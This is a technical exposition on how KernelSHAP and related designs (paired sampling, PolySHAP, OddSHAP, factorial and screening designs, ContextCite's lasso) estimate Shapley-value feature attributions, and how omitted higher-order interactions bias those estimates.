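KernelSHAP starts from the average of each feature's first-in and last-in contributions, then adds the same correction to every average so that they sum to the required total. When interactions involve at most two features, the averages already sum to this total, so the correction is zero.

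The correction matters when a few features take part in larger interactions. Only dividends that include feature i affect aᵢ, so aᵢ is exact if feature i has no interactions larger than pairs, even if other features do. KernelSHAP can lose this exactness because its correction spreads a discrepancy caused by some features over all of them. Mayer and Wüthrich give an example with five features, two of which have only main effects and a shared pair term. One order and its reverse gave the exact values for these two, −0.8153 and −0.1830. KernelSHAP, with 100 random sets and their complements, gave −0.8593 for the first.

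### Odd and even parts

The designs above all use paired sampling, which means they evaluate the model on sets and their complements. Researchers used paired sampling to improve KernelSHAP for several years before anyone explained in general why it helps. The explanation is easiest to see in the Fourier expansion, which codes a kept feature as z = +1 and a replaced one as z = −1.

Replacing a set with its complement changes the sign of every z. A product of one, three or five z's changes sign with them, while a product of two or four stays the same, as does the constant. Any value function therefore splits into an odd part and an even part:

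v_odd(S) = ½ [v(S) − v(complement of S)]

v_even(S) = ½ [v(S) + v(complement of S)]

The odd part contains the Fourier terms of odd order, and the even part contains the rest. In the running example, v = 1.75 + 1.25z₁ + 0.75z₂ + 0.25z₁z₂, so the odd part is 1.25z₁ + 0.75z₂ and the even part is 1.75 + 0.25z₁z₂.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, build their account of paired sampling on the fact that Shapley values depend only on the odd part. The proof takes two lines. Let v be even, and let S and T again be the two groups into which the features other than i divide:

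1. The complement of "T with i" is S, and the complement of T is "S with i", so v(T with i) − v(T) = −[v(S with i) − v(S)].
2. The Shapley formula gives both changes the same weight, because |T| = p − 1 − |S|, so they cancel and φᵢ = 0.

The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so the even part of any v contributes nothing to v's Shapley values. This is why the rule in the first section for calculating Shapley values from Fourier coefficients uses only odd-sized sets.

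### Exact results from paired KernelSHAP

Paired sampling separates the two parts inside the regression as well. Let e(S) be the error of the fitted function on S, and split it into odd and even parts. For a set and its complement,

e(S)² + e(complement of S)² = 2 e_odd(S)² + 2 e_even(S)²

KernelSHAP's weights are the same for sizes s and p − s, so the whole sum of squares separates in this way. The constraints fix the even part of KernelSHAP's linear function at ½ [v(none) + v(all)]. The attributions therefore affect only the odd error, and the regression fits them to the odd part of v alone.

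If v has no interactions above order two, its odd part consists of first-order terms, which a linear function can match exactly. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that paired KernelSHAP therefore returns the exact Shapley values as soon as its sample determines a unique solution. The sets can be of any size, and the user can choose them at random or by design.

The regression has a unique solution only if its design matrix has rank p − 1, since the constraint on the attributions' sum then determines the last attribution. Reaching that rank requires evaluating at least p − 1 sets and their complements. Including v(none) and v(all), the minimum is 2(p − 1) + 2 = 2p evaluations.

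Mayer and Wüthrich also write that any p − 1 linearly independent sets will do, but this condition is slightly too weak. With three features, the sets {1, 2} and {3} have the codes (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are linearly independent. But each set is the complement of the other, so they form only one pair and the regression has no unique solution. The codes of the chosen sets and of the full set, here (1, 1, 1), must together be linearly independent. The single-feature sets for all features but one meet this condition.

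No other design can guarantee exact values for every such v with fewer than 2p evaluations. Finding all p Shapley values requires p independent combinations of outputs in which the even terms cancel. The ±1 codes of the chosen sets must also span all p dimensions, and when they do, at least p of the sets' even parts are linearly independent. With m evaluations, at most m − p independent combinations can then cancel the even terms. Since p such combinations are needed, m must be at least 2p.

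### The same answer as a fit with all pairs

Interactions in trained models are rarely limited to two features, and the theorem does not explain why paired sampling improves estimates for other models. Fumagalli and colleagues proved a more general result in *PolySHAP*. Their method adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's linear function and then divides each fitted term equally among its features. If it includes every pair term and uses the same paired sample, it gives the same Shapley estimates as paired KernelSHAP. This holds for any value function, so paired KernelSHAP gets the benefit of modelling all pairs without estimating any pair terms. Mayer and Wüthrich's theorem follows as a special case, because a fit with all pair terms reproduces a second-order v exactly.

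Separating odd and even errors gives a short proof. The odd part of a pair term x₁x₂ is (z₁ + z₂)/4, a sum of first-order terms that the linear function already contains. Adding pair terms to the regression therefore adds freedom only in the even part, which does not affect Shapley values.

The theorem in *PolySHAP* requires the design matrix to have full column rank for both regressions, so that each has a unique solution. With 100 features, the larger regression estimates 100 main effects and 4,950 pair terms, so it needs at least 5,050 evaluations in addition to v(none). Paired samples need almost twice as many, because each pair of evaluations gives only one equation for the even part. That part has 4,951 coefficients including the constant, so the user needs 4,951 pairs, or 9,902 evaluations.

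With a smaller sample, the larger regression has infinitely many solutions. As long as the sample determines the odd part, these solutions differ only in the even part, so they all still give the same Shapley values as paired KernelSHAP.

In experiments for *PolySHAP*, Fumagalli and colleagues also found that, with paired samples, fitting all terms up to order three gave the same Shapley estimates as fitting all terms up to order four. They conjectured that this holds for every odd order k and the next order, k + 1, but their proof for k = 1 did not extend to larger k. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues have since proved the conjecture in *An Odd Estimator*. Going from an odd order k to k + 1 adds only Fourier terms of even order, so the odd part of the fit stays the same.

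### When pairing is worth its cost

Evaluating a set's complement uses an evaluation that could have gone to a new, unrelated set. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that, in large samples, n complementary pairs never give a larger variance than n single sets. But n pairs require 2n evaluations, so their result does not show whether pairs or single sets are better for the same number of evaluations.

When KernelSHAP samples sets singly, the variance of its estimates is the sum of a contribution from the odd errors and one from the even errors. Pairing each set with its complement removes the even contribution but halves the number of independent draws, which doubles the odd contribution. For the same number of model evaluations, pairing therefore gives a smaller variance if the even contribution is larger than the odd one. After a linear fit, the largest even errors usually come from interactions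 between two features, and the largest odd errors from interactions among three. Pairing thus relies on a form of effect hierarchy, in which two-feature interactions together matter more than three-feature interactions.

Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues likewise caution that paired sampling is not guaranteed to do better, since it halves the number of rows in the regression. But in their comparison with 10,000 evaluations, unpaired versions of their estimator did worse on every dataset.

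### The cost with 100 features

| What the user assumes or fits | Evaluations | With p = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No interactions | p + 1 | 101 |
| Interactions up to order two, one order and its reverse | 2p | 200 |
| Interactions up to order two, first in and last in | 2p + 2 | 202 |
| Explicit fit of all main effects and pairs | at least p(p + 1)/2 | at least 5,050 |
| Interactions up to order four | p² + p + 2 | 10,102 |
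| Nothing | 2^p | 1.27 × 10³⁰ |

Allowing for every possible pairwise interaction takes only twice as many evaluations as assuming no interactions. A user who can run 202 evaluations therefore has little reason to rely on the stronger assumption, unless each evaluation takes a lot of time or compute.

The row for order four comes from another formula by Hu and Wang, which combines average changes at the two ends of the size range. Orders three and four have the same formula, as we would expect from the argument about odd and even terms. Calculating all the attributions requires evaluating every set that keeps or replaces at most two features, so the number of evaluations grows with the square of p.

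By default, *permshap* averages each evaluation over up to 200 baseline rows, so 200 evaluations can require 40,000 model runs. At a hundred runs a second, one explanation would then take almost seven minutes instead of two seconds.

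## How attributions go wrong when larger interactions are present

If no interaction involves more than two features, about 2p evaluations are enough to compute exact Shapley values for a model with p features. If the model contains larger interactions, the same calculation still returns attributions with the correct total, but individual attributions can be several times too large or have the wrong sign. The errors follow a formula that experimenters use to compare designs.

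### The alias formula

Suppose a user evaluates the model on several feature sets and writes the outputs in a column y. The user then fits a linear model whose terms are the columns of a matrix X₁, with one row for each evaluation. The value function also contains terms that the fit leaves out. Let these be the columns of X₂, so that

y = X₁b₁ + X₂b₂

where b₁ and b₂ are the true coefficients. Least squares estimates b₁ as (X₁′X₁)⁻¹X₁′y, where X₁′ is X₁ with its rows and columns exchanged. Substituting the first equation for y gives

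estimate of b₁ = b₁ + (X₁′X₁)⁻¹X₁′X₂b₂

The last term is the error. The matrix (X₁′X₁)⁻¹X₁′X₂ in front of b₂ is the alias matrix, with a row for each fitted term and a column for each omitted one. An entry of 0.4 means that 40% of the omitted term's coefficient is added to the fitted term's estimate. An omitted term adds no error if its column in X₂ is orthogonal to every column of X₁, because its entries in the alias matrix are then all zero.

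KernelSHAP also uses a weight matrix W, which goes after each X₁′ in the formula. Herren and colleagues first subtract one feature's column from the others to build in the constraint on the attributions' sum.

Repeating the runs of an industrial experiment averages out measurement noise, but a deterministic model has no such noise, so the whole error is bias. Running the same design again gives the same outputs and the same wrong estimates. The standard errors that regression software reports don't measure this bias. Copying every row ten times would cut them to about a third without changing the estimates.

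When the fit uses the 0/1 codes, Shapley values require aliasing to add a third of each triple's dividend to the estimate for each of its three features, and none to the estimates for other features. Attributions go wrong when the design produces different shares.

### Crediting a feature that the model does not use

The smallest example has three features, coded +1 and −1 as before. The model computes z₁z₂ and does not use feature 3. To save compute, the user runs only the four sets for which z₃ = z₁z₂, which is half of the full design:

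| Features kept | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Output z₁z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The output column matches the z₃ column, so a linear fit gives z₃ a coefficient of 1 and the other two features 0. Switching feature 3 on moves z₃ from −1 to +1, so its attribution is 2. The true Shapley values are all zero, since the output is 1 both with no features and with all three. The fit also reproduces all four outputs perfectly, so the user can't detect the error from the residuals.

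A second user might run the other four sets, for which z₃ = −z₁z₂. The same fit would then give feature 3 an attribution of −2. These four sets are the complements of the first four. Paired sampling runs each set with its complement, so in this simple case it would include both halves and the errors would cancel.

Experimenters grade designs by resolution, which measures how many features an interaction must involve before it can distort a main effect. George Box and J. Stuart Hunter introduced the measure in 1961. By their definition, as restated in *Box-Hunter resolution in nonregular fractional factorial designs* (Beder and Diestelkamp, 2015), a design has resolution R if no effect of k features is aliased with any effect of fewer than R − k features. Many standard designs, called regular designs, consist of all runs that satisfy one or more equations, such as z₁z₂z₃ = 1. The highest resolution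 of a regular design is the number of features in the shortest product that stays constant over the runs. In the half-fraction above, z₁z₂z₃ always equals 1, so the resolution is three, written III.

- Resolution III keeps main effects separate from each other, but some are aliased with two-feature interactions.
- Resolution IV also keeps main effects separate from two-feature interactions, but some are aliased with three-feature interactions.
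- Resolution V keeps main effects and two-feature interactions separate from each other, but some main effects are aliased with four-feature interactions and some two-feature interactions with three-feature ones.

The welding experiment had resolution III, so the effect listed for thickness could equally have been an interaction between drying period and material. Beder and Diestelkamp also prove that a design without repeated runs has a maximum resolution of t + 1, where t is the largest number such that every group of t factors takes all combinations of its values equally often. The railway's engineers had balanced every pair of factors this way but not every group of three, so t was 2.

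Resolution IV is enough for exact Shapley values when interactions involve at most two features. It offers no protection against larger ones. Take four features and the eight sets for which z₁z₂z₃z₄ = 1: the empty set, the full set and the six pairs. Each set's complement is also in the design, and eight evaluations is 2p. Now suppose the model computes z₂z₃z₄. On all eight sets this product equals z₁, so KernelSHAP returns these attributions:

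| Feature | Shapley value | KernelSHAP, 8 evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Sum | 2 | 2 |

The only inert feature gets all the credit. The sum is right and the fit is perfect, but every attribution is wrong.

### Features that matter only together

In a regular design, two effects are either completely aliased or not aliased. Most attribution designs are not regular, and their aliasing is usually partial. An important case is KernelSHAP on the 2p + 2 sets that keep none, one, all but one, or all of the p features.

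Suppose the model outputs 1 if k particular features are all present and 0 otherwise, with k at least 2. This function is the logical AND of the k features, and its only dividend is 1, for the whole group. The true attributions are 1/k for each feature in the group and 0 for the rest. On the 2p + 2 sets, KernelSHAP reaches different values in three steps:

1. Adding any feature alone to the baseline changes nothing. Removing a feature from the full input lowers the output by 1 if the feature is in the group and by 0 otherwise. The average of the two changes is 1/2 for each of the k features and 0 for the others.
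2. These averages sum to k/2, but the attributions must sum to v(all) − v(none) = 1.
3. KernelSHAP spreads the difference evenly over all p features by adding (1 − k/2)/p to each.

Each feature in the group therefore gets 1/2 + (1 − k/2)/p, and each inert feature gets (1 − k/2)/p. With k = 2 the correction is zero and the values are exact. With k = 3 and p = 6, each feature in the group gets 5/12 instead of 1/3, and each inert feature gets −1/12 instead of 0. The table shows how the errors grow with 100 features.

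| Features in the AND | True value for each | Estimate for each | Estimate for each inert feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.495 | −0.005 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.485 | −0.015 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.41 | −0.09 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | −0.24 |

With ten features in the group, each gets nearly five times its true value. The 90 inert features get −0.04 each, or −3.6 altogether. A user could mistake this for weak evidence against the prediction, spread over most of the input. Without KernelSHAP's correction, the inert features would correctly get 0 and the attributions would sum to 5 instead of 1, so the user could see that something was wrong.

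The ranking of the features can also change. If we add a feature with a main effect of 0.3 to the model with the ten-way AND, it has the largest true attribution, 0.3 compared with 0.1 for each of the ten. But the attributions computed from the 2p + 2 sets are 0.26 for the added feature and 0.46 for each of the ten, so the most important feature ranks eleventh.

Exactly the same errors arise for a logical OR, where the model outputs 1 if at least one of the k features is present. Since OR(S) = 1 − AND(complement of S), the two functions have the same odd part, and paired KernelSHAP depends only on the odd part.

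Because least squares is linear in the outputs, the errors from several interactions add up, each in proportion to its dividend. The running example with a third-order term, v = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + 3x₁x₂x₃, has one triple with a dividend of 3. Among six features, this triple adds 3 × 5/12 = 1.25 to each of its own features and −0.25 to each of the other three:

| Feature | Shapley value | KernelSHAP, 14 evaluations | KernelSHAP, 44 evaluations |
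|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.56 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.56 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0 each | −0.25 each | −0.06 each |
| Sum | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The last column adds all sets that keep or replace exactly two features, which leaves out only the 20 sets of size three. The error falls to a quarter. Hu and Wang's formula for interactions up to order four would give the exact values from the same 44 outputs, so the remaining error comes from the linear fit, not a lack of data.

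Even the 14 outputs would be enough if the user knew which triple to include, because adding the single term z₁z₂z₃ to the regression makes the attributions exact. But the user can't find this triple from those outputs. Six features form 20 triples, and adding any one of them lets the regression match the odd part of v perfectly on all 14 sets. Adding z₄z₅z₆, for example, gives attributions of 4, 3, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, which are less accurate than those from the regression with no triple.

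### Removing one feature at a time

Even two-feature interactions can mislead a user who removes one word or image patch at a time. Suppose a language model answers a question from a document. If it needs two sentences together, it can't answer when either one is deleted, so each appears responsible for the whole answer. If either sentence is enough, deleting only one changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant.

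| How the output depends on two features | Removing each from the full input | Adding each to the baseline | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND (both needed) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | ½ and ½ |
| OR (either is enough) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | ½ and ½ |

Removing feature i from the full input changes the output by the sum of all dividends that contain i, each counted in full. An AND of two features has a single dividend of 1, so each feature gets an attribution of 1. An OR expands to x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂, so each feature's main effect of 1 cancels with the interaction of −1, and both features get zero.

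The errors grow with the size of the group. If an answer needs ten sentences, deleting any one of them changes the output by 1, so each gets full credit and the total is 10, even though deleting all ten also changes the output by only 1. If ten sentences all state the same fact, none gets any credit, because the output stays the same even when nine are deleted together. Such repetition is common in long documents, so a user who relies on single deletions could wrongly conclude that the model did not use the document.

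Averaging the effects of removing and adding a feature solves the problem for two features but not for ten. Each of the ten sentences would get an attribution of 1/2 instead of 1/10, in both the AND and the OR case.

### When exact Shapley values hide an interaction

All the errors described so far are differences between an estimate and the true Shapley value, so enough evaluations would remove them. Even when a user evaluates all 2^p sets, however, the attribution still loses information, because the p Shapley values are too few to determine 2^p coefficients.

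Consider a model that computes the exclusive-or of two on/off inputs, so its output is 1 if exactly one of them is on. The target is (1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0). The value function is

v(none) = 0, v(1) = 1, v(2) = 1, v(1,2) = 0

A model with the Fourier expansion v = ½ − ½z₁z₂ uses only two features, yet both get a Shapley value of zero, the same as a feature that has no effect on the output. Feature 1 raises the output by 1 if it is turned on first and lowers it by 1 if it is turned on second, so its average contribution is zero. The same holds for feature 2. v is an even function, and the Shapley values of even functions are always zero.

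No estimator can repair this, since zero is the correct Shapley value. The user needs a different kind of output, such as a list of interactions with their coefficients. A different baseline can also give the features nonzero attributions. Averaging over all four possible baseline rows with equal weight gives each feature −1/4, because changing one input from 0 to 1 lowers the output when the other is already 1.

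Both kinds of loss can occur in the same model. For an exclusive-or of three features, which outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on, the exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. A three-way AND has the same Shapley values, even though it outputs 0 when exactly one feature is on and the exclusive-or outputs 1. KernelSHAP on the 14 outermost sets for six features adds estimation bias, giving 2/3 to each of the three features and −1/3 to each inert one. With more evaluations the estimates would approach 1/3 and 0, but you still could not tell from them whether the model computes an AND or an exclusive-or.

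### What random sampling changes

A fixed design always assigns the same interactions to the same features. If the user draws the feature sets at random, the assignment varies between samples and weakens as the sample size grows.

Suppose the user samples n sets for the model that computes z₁z₂, with every set equally likely. In a linear fit, the coefficient of z₃ is approximately the average of z₁z₂z₃ over the sample. This product was 1 in every run of the half-fraction above, but in a random sample it is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average is typically about 1/√n in magnitude. The false coefficient is then around 0.1 with 100 evaluations and 0.01 with 10,000.

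Pairing each set with its complement removes this error, but an omitted three-feature interaction such as z₂z₃z₄ still affects the coefficient of z₁, because the product z₁z₂z₃z₄ has the same value on a set and its complement. Since n evaluations give only n/2 independent draws, the typical error is √(2/n), which is 0.14 with 100 evaluations and 0.014 with 10,000. Many omitted interactions together produce an error of about √(2/n) times the square root of their combined variance, and halving that error takes four times as many evaluations.

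KernelSHAP needs sets of all sizes. These can be drawn by choosing every size equally often and correcting for this in the regression weights, as Fumagalli and colleagues do in their *PolySHAP* experiments. Sampling this way also makes large ANDs easier to detect, because many of the sampled sets are nearly complete. With 100 features, about one in twelve sampled sets keeps ten particular features when every size from 1 to 99 is equally likely, compared with one in 1,024 when every set is equally likely.

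With correct weights, the sampled regression is a consistent estimator: as the sample grows, it approaches the regression on all 2^p sets, and its attributions approach the exact Shapley values. Random sampling also makes the error easier to notice, because a new sample gives different attributions, while a fixed design gives the same wrong ones each time. Any single sample still contains the error, and rerunning the model on the same sets does not reduce it.

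Some faster methods are not consistent. They train a second model, such as an ensemble of decision trees, to predict v(S) from the list of kept features, and report the second model's Shapley values. If the second model cannot represent v exactly, the error can persist however many evaluations the user runs. RegressionMSR, a method by R. Teal Witter and colleagues, corrects for the difference between the trees' predictions and the actual outputs. In a comparison by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues on film reviews with 14 words or word pieces, the correction cut the mean squared error from 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵.

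### Adding interactions to the fit

A user can therefore reduce the error by running more evaluations or, as *PolySHAP* does, by adding interaction terms to the regression. The extra terms do not change what the method estimates. With all 2^p sets, it returns the exact Shapley values whichever interactions the user includes.

Adding interaction terms lowers the best possible error of the fit, but getting close to that error takes more evaluations because there are more coefficients to determine from the sample. Fumagalli and colleagues apply a theorem by Christopher Musco and Witter, which covers sets drawn with suitable probabilities. To bring the squared error close to the lowest that the terms allow, the number of evaluations must grow roughly in proportion to the number of terms.

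To measure the balance, they took 15 attribution problems with 8 to 101 features and explained 30 predictions in each. The models included random forests for tables, neural networks for images and DistilBERT, a small language model, for film reviews. For every problem, they could calculate the true Shapley values, either from the structure of the trees or by evaluating every feature set. They gave each method between p + 1 and 20,000 evaluations, where p is the number of features, or at most 2^p if that was below 20,000, and measured the mean squared error.

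Without paired sampling, fits with pair terms were more accurate than KernelSHAP, and fits with triples were more accurate still, once there were enough evaluations to fit the added terms. With paired sampling, adding pairs made no difference, as expected from the theory, but adding triples improved the estimates. The third-order fit was the most accurate method on five of the tabular problems, which had between 8 and 30 features. Even including half of the triples or fewer helped when evaluations were limited.

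The gains were smaller with 60 or more features. Sixty features form 34,220 triples, which is more than the largest budget of 20,000 evaluations. The regression could therefore include only a small part of them, and there was no way to identify which ones mattered.

*An Odd Estimator* addresses this with OddSHAP, which uses two facts about Shapley values. Only odd-order Fourier terms affect them, so the regression can omit every pair and every four-feature interaction. And if only a few of the remaining terms are large, a preliminary search may find them. The method has three steps:

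1. Draw paired sets and calculate the odd part of the output for each pair.
2. Train an ensemble of decision trees on the sampled outputs and list its largest odd-order Fourier coefficients.
3. Fit a weighted regression with all main effects and the listed interactions, and calculate the Shapley values from its coefficients.

The trees select terms but do not set their final coefficients, so the method remains consistent. By default, the method fits one term for every ten evaluations. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, there are too few evaluations to fit all the main effects, so it returns the trees' Shapley values instead.

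Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested OddSHAP on eight attribution problems, with 30 predictions each. With 10,000 evaluations and about 1,000 terms, its mean squared error was 6 to 62 times smaller than that of the same regression without interactions, and the improvement was even larger on a set of real-estate prices. Adding too many terms made the estimates worse, because the regression began to overfit the sample. OddSHAP's running time grows with the cube of the number of evaluations, because the number of terms increases with the number of evaluations.

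They also tested the fixed-design method from *Fast approximation of Shapley values through fractional factorial designs* (2025), by Zhou, Mee, Hamers and colleagues. It treats each feature as a two-level factor and, under certain conditions, gives exact Shapley values from fewer than 4p² − 4 evaluations. The version tested is exact when no interaction involves five or more features. The table compares the methods at about 100 evaluations per feature. Each number is the mean squared error divided by that of a linear fit to paired random sets, so values below 1 are improvements.

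| Problem | Features | Fit with all triples | OddSHAP | Fixed factorial design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (DistilBERT) | 14 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 21 |
| Images (vision transformer) | 16 | 1.09 | 0.37 | 15 |
| Real-estate prices (trees) | 15 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Breast cancer (trees) | 30 | 1.25 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Health survey (trees) | 79 | – | 0.09 | – |
| Crime rates (trees) | 101 | – | 0.17 | – |

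Adding the triples cut the error about a thousandfold on the real-estate data but brought no improvement on the two neural networks at this evaluation budget. For the film reviews, a full third-order fit has 469 terms, while OddSHAP used about 144 and was more accurate because it could choose interactions of any odd order. For the breast-cancer data, the third-order fit had to estimate 4,525 terms from only 2,281 evaluations, which may explain why it did worse than the linear fit.

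The fixed design did very well on both tree models, with an error 50 times smaller than the linear fit's on the breast-cancer data. On the neural networks, its error was 15 and 21 times larger than the linear fit's, even though the linear fit has no interaction terms. The linear fit used random sets, so the interactions it left out partly averaged out, while the fixed design assigned large interactions to the same features every time. Adding random evaluations to the factorial method to correct this bias reduced its error on images to about twice that of the linear fit, but did not help on the film reviews.

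## Few evaluations when only a few features matter, and what screening misses

If only five of a model's 100 features affect its output, 32 evaluations are enough to compute exact Shapley values, even if all five interact. The number would be the same if the model had a million features. But the user has to know which five features matter, and finding them is most of the work.

### Designs that suit any small group

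Box and Meyer's case for factor sparsity depends on a property called projection. In a regular design of resolution d + 1, the columns for any d factors contain all 2^d combinations of those factors, each equally often. This is because a regular design leaves out combinations only through its defining equations, and at resolution d + 1 each equation involves at least d + 1 factors, so none restricts a group of d. The runs therefore already include a full factorial experiment on the active factors, whichever d they turn out to be.

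Box and Meyer show how the same 16 runs can serve different numbers of factors:

| Factors | Resolution | Active factors allowed | Possible groups of that size | Runs per combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | III | 2 | 105 | 4 |
| 8 | IV | 3 | 56 | 2 |
| 5 | V | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The design for eight factors also covers all 16 combinations in 56 of the 70 groups of four.

Projection lets the analyst estimate every effect of the active factors once they are known, but it does not always reveal which factors are active. The four-run design in the previous section contains all four combinations of every pair, yet it cannot distinguish a model that computes z₁z₂ from one that computes z₃. Box and Meyer choose between such explanations by calculating from the data how likely each effect is to be active. They assume in advance that 30% of effects are active, with ten times the spread of inert ones.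 In the injection-moulding experiment, this method picked out the three large effects and left screw speed as a possible fourth. Varying the two assumptions over the ranges seen in textbook experiments made little difference.

### Two stages for a model

A user who assumes factor sparsity can work in two stages:

1. Search for the d active features.
2. Evaluate all 2^d combinations of these features with the others at the baseline, calculate Shapley values from the outputs, and give every other feature zero.

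The second stage takes 32 evaluations for five active features, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for 20. Herren and colleagues give an example with three active features, where the overall average and seven other averages over the baseline data are enough. They require the main effects of the three features to account for nearly all the variance, in which case three of the seven would be enough. The other four matter only if the features interact.

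One more evaluation, with only the active features kept, partly checks whether the other features are inert. If they are, the output is the same as with all features kept.

### How many evaluations the search needs

Computer scientists call a function that depends on at most d of its n variables a d-junta. *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries* (Bshouty and Costa, 2017) collects and improves the bounds on how many evaluations it takes to learn a d-junta exactly.

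The lower bound holds because a search that is certain to succeed must include every combination of values for every group of d features. If one combination never occurred in the user's runs, a model that outputs 1 on that combination and 0 otherwise would output 0 in every run, and the user could not distinguish it from a model that always outputs 0. This requirement is Box and Meyer's projection property without the equal counts. Meeting it takes at least on the order of 2^d log n evaluations, and d·2^d·log n are enough.

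Random feature sets do almost as well. With m random sets, the probability of missing any combination is at most

C(n, d) × 2^d × (1 − 2^−d)^m

For five active features among 100, 826 random sets bring this below 1%. For five among 1,000, it takes 1,191.

The user can then find the active features by bisection:

1. Among the evaluated sets, find two that agree on all active features found so far but give different outputs.
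2. Starting from one of them, switch half of the features on which they differ, and evaluate the result. Its output must differ from that of at least one of the two original sets.
3. Continue with that pair, halving the difference each time, until the two sets differ in a single feature. That feature is active.

With 100 features, each search takes at most seven evaluations, so finding five features takes at most 35. The 32 combinations needed for the second stage are already among the first 826 sets, so the total is at most 861 evaluations.

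Bshouty and Costa also give a randomized algorithm that, with failure probability at most δ, needs on the order of d log n + 2^d log(1/δ) evaluations, close to their lower bound of d log n + 2^d. Their bounds are for outputs of 0 or 1, while the bisection above works for any numerical output, provided that inert features have no effect at all. The 2^d term remains even for approximate answers. *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) states that learning to an accuracy of 1/5 takes at least on the order of 2^d + log n evaluations on a classical computer.

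The number of evaluations needed is very different if we limit the order of interactions instead of the number of features that matter. *Low-Degree Learning and the Metric Entropy of Polynomials* (Eskenazis, Ivanisvili and Streck, 2022) proves that exact learning of a function with limited interaction order takes as many evaluations as the function has possible coefficients. The table compares this with the junta search above, which succeeds with 99% probability.

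| Assumption about v | Evaluations to recover v, p = 100 | p = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on five unknown features | 861 | 1,241 |
| Interactions up to order two | 5,051 | 500,501 |
| Interactions up to order three | 166,751 | 166,667,501 |
| Interactions up to order five | 79,375,496 | 8.3 × 10¹² |

These are the costs of recovering the whole value function. Shapley values alone take only 2p evaluations when interactions stop at order two.

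The gap narrows if the user accepts a small average error. *Learning Low-Degree Functions from a Logarithmic Number of Random Queries* (Eskenazis and Ivanisvili, 2021) proved that the number of random evaluations then needs to grow only with log n, if the output always lies between −1 and 1. The number still rises steeply with the order of the interactions and the accuracy required. The proof works because a bounded function of low order must have most of its variance in a few coefficients, so an algorithm can ignore the small ones.

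A small average error does not guarantee good attributions. Predicting zero everywhere for (z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀₀₀)/1000 gives a mean squared error of only 0.001, but it misses the function's entire rise from −1 to 1 when all the features are switched on.

Trained models rarely have features with exactly no effect, so a bound for approximate juntas is more relevant. Eskenazis and colleagues consider functions that differ from a d-junta by a mean squared error of at most η. With d = 5 and 100 features, their bound guarantees a total error of at most 2η + 0.1, with 99% probability, from about 240,000 random evaluations. With 1,000 features, the number rises to about 360,000. These are worst-case guarantees, and practical methods use far fewer evaluations by assuming more.

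### Screening by main effects

The most common shortcut is to look for main effects and assume that every active feature has one. In 1946, Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published designs that estimate up to N − 1 main effects from N runs, where N is a multiple of four. The 12-run design handles 11 features, and each pair of features appears in each of its four combinations in three runs, so no main effect distorts the estimate of another.

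A Plackett–Burman design for 100 features needs 104 runs, slightly more than the 101 it takes to add each feature alone to the baseline. In factory experiments, the design is useful because every estimate averages the measurement noise over all the runs. For a deterministic model, which has no such noise, the design is useful because it measures each feature's effect across many combinations of the other features instead of only at the baseline.

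Supersaturated designs have fewer runs than features. In 1993, Dennis Lin constructed them by cutting Plackett–Burman designs in half. He kept only the runs in which a chosen column is plus, then deleted that column. The 12-run design becomes a six-run design for ten features, and the 104-run design becomes a 52-run design for up to 102. The main effects are partly aliased with each other, so the analyst has to assume that only a few are active.

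### Screening groups by bisection

Group screening tests many features with one evaluation. The user first evaluates the model with no features kept, which gives the baseline output, and with all features kept. If the outputs differ, the user splits the features into halves and evaluates the model with each half kept alone. The user discards any half that gives the baseline output and splits the others again, until only single features remain.

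With 1,024 features, the search takes ten rounds of splitting. If five features are active, at most five groups survive each round, so the search needs at most ten evaluations per round and 102 in total. Group screening needs far fewer evaluations than the junta search because it assumes that adding a group with an active feature to the baseline changes the output.

### The lasso and ContextCite

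The lasso is a linear regression that favours small coefficients. It minimizes

½ × (mean squared error) + λ × Σ |βᵢ|

The penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and a larger λ sets more of them to zero. When there are fewer evaluations than features, ordinary least squares has infinitely many solutions, but the lasso can still find the right coefficients if few of them are large and the columns of the design are not too strongly correlated.

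Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, used the lasso to trace a language model's answer back to sentences in its prompt. Their method has three steps:

1. Choose random sets of sentences, keeping each sentence with probability one half, and delete the rest from the prompt.
2. For each set, calculate the probability q that the model would give its original answer, and convert it to log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)).
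3. Fit a lasso to the log-odds and report the coefficients as attributions.

In their main example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a 98-sentence text, and the lasso needed only 32 evaluations. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer. The log-odds formed four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or deleting those two sentences, and deleting both had about the same effect as adding up the effects of deleting each alone.

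Cohen-Wang and colleagues also checked whether such sparsity is common. They called a sentence relevant if deleting it changed the probability of the answer by a factor of at least two. For news summaries and question answering, few sentences were usually relevant, even in long texts. With few evaluations, the lasso also predicted the outputs for new sets better than ordinary least squares. But deleting one sentence at a time misses facts that the text states twice, so the true number of active sentences could be higher.

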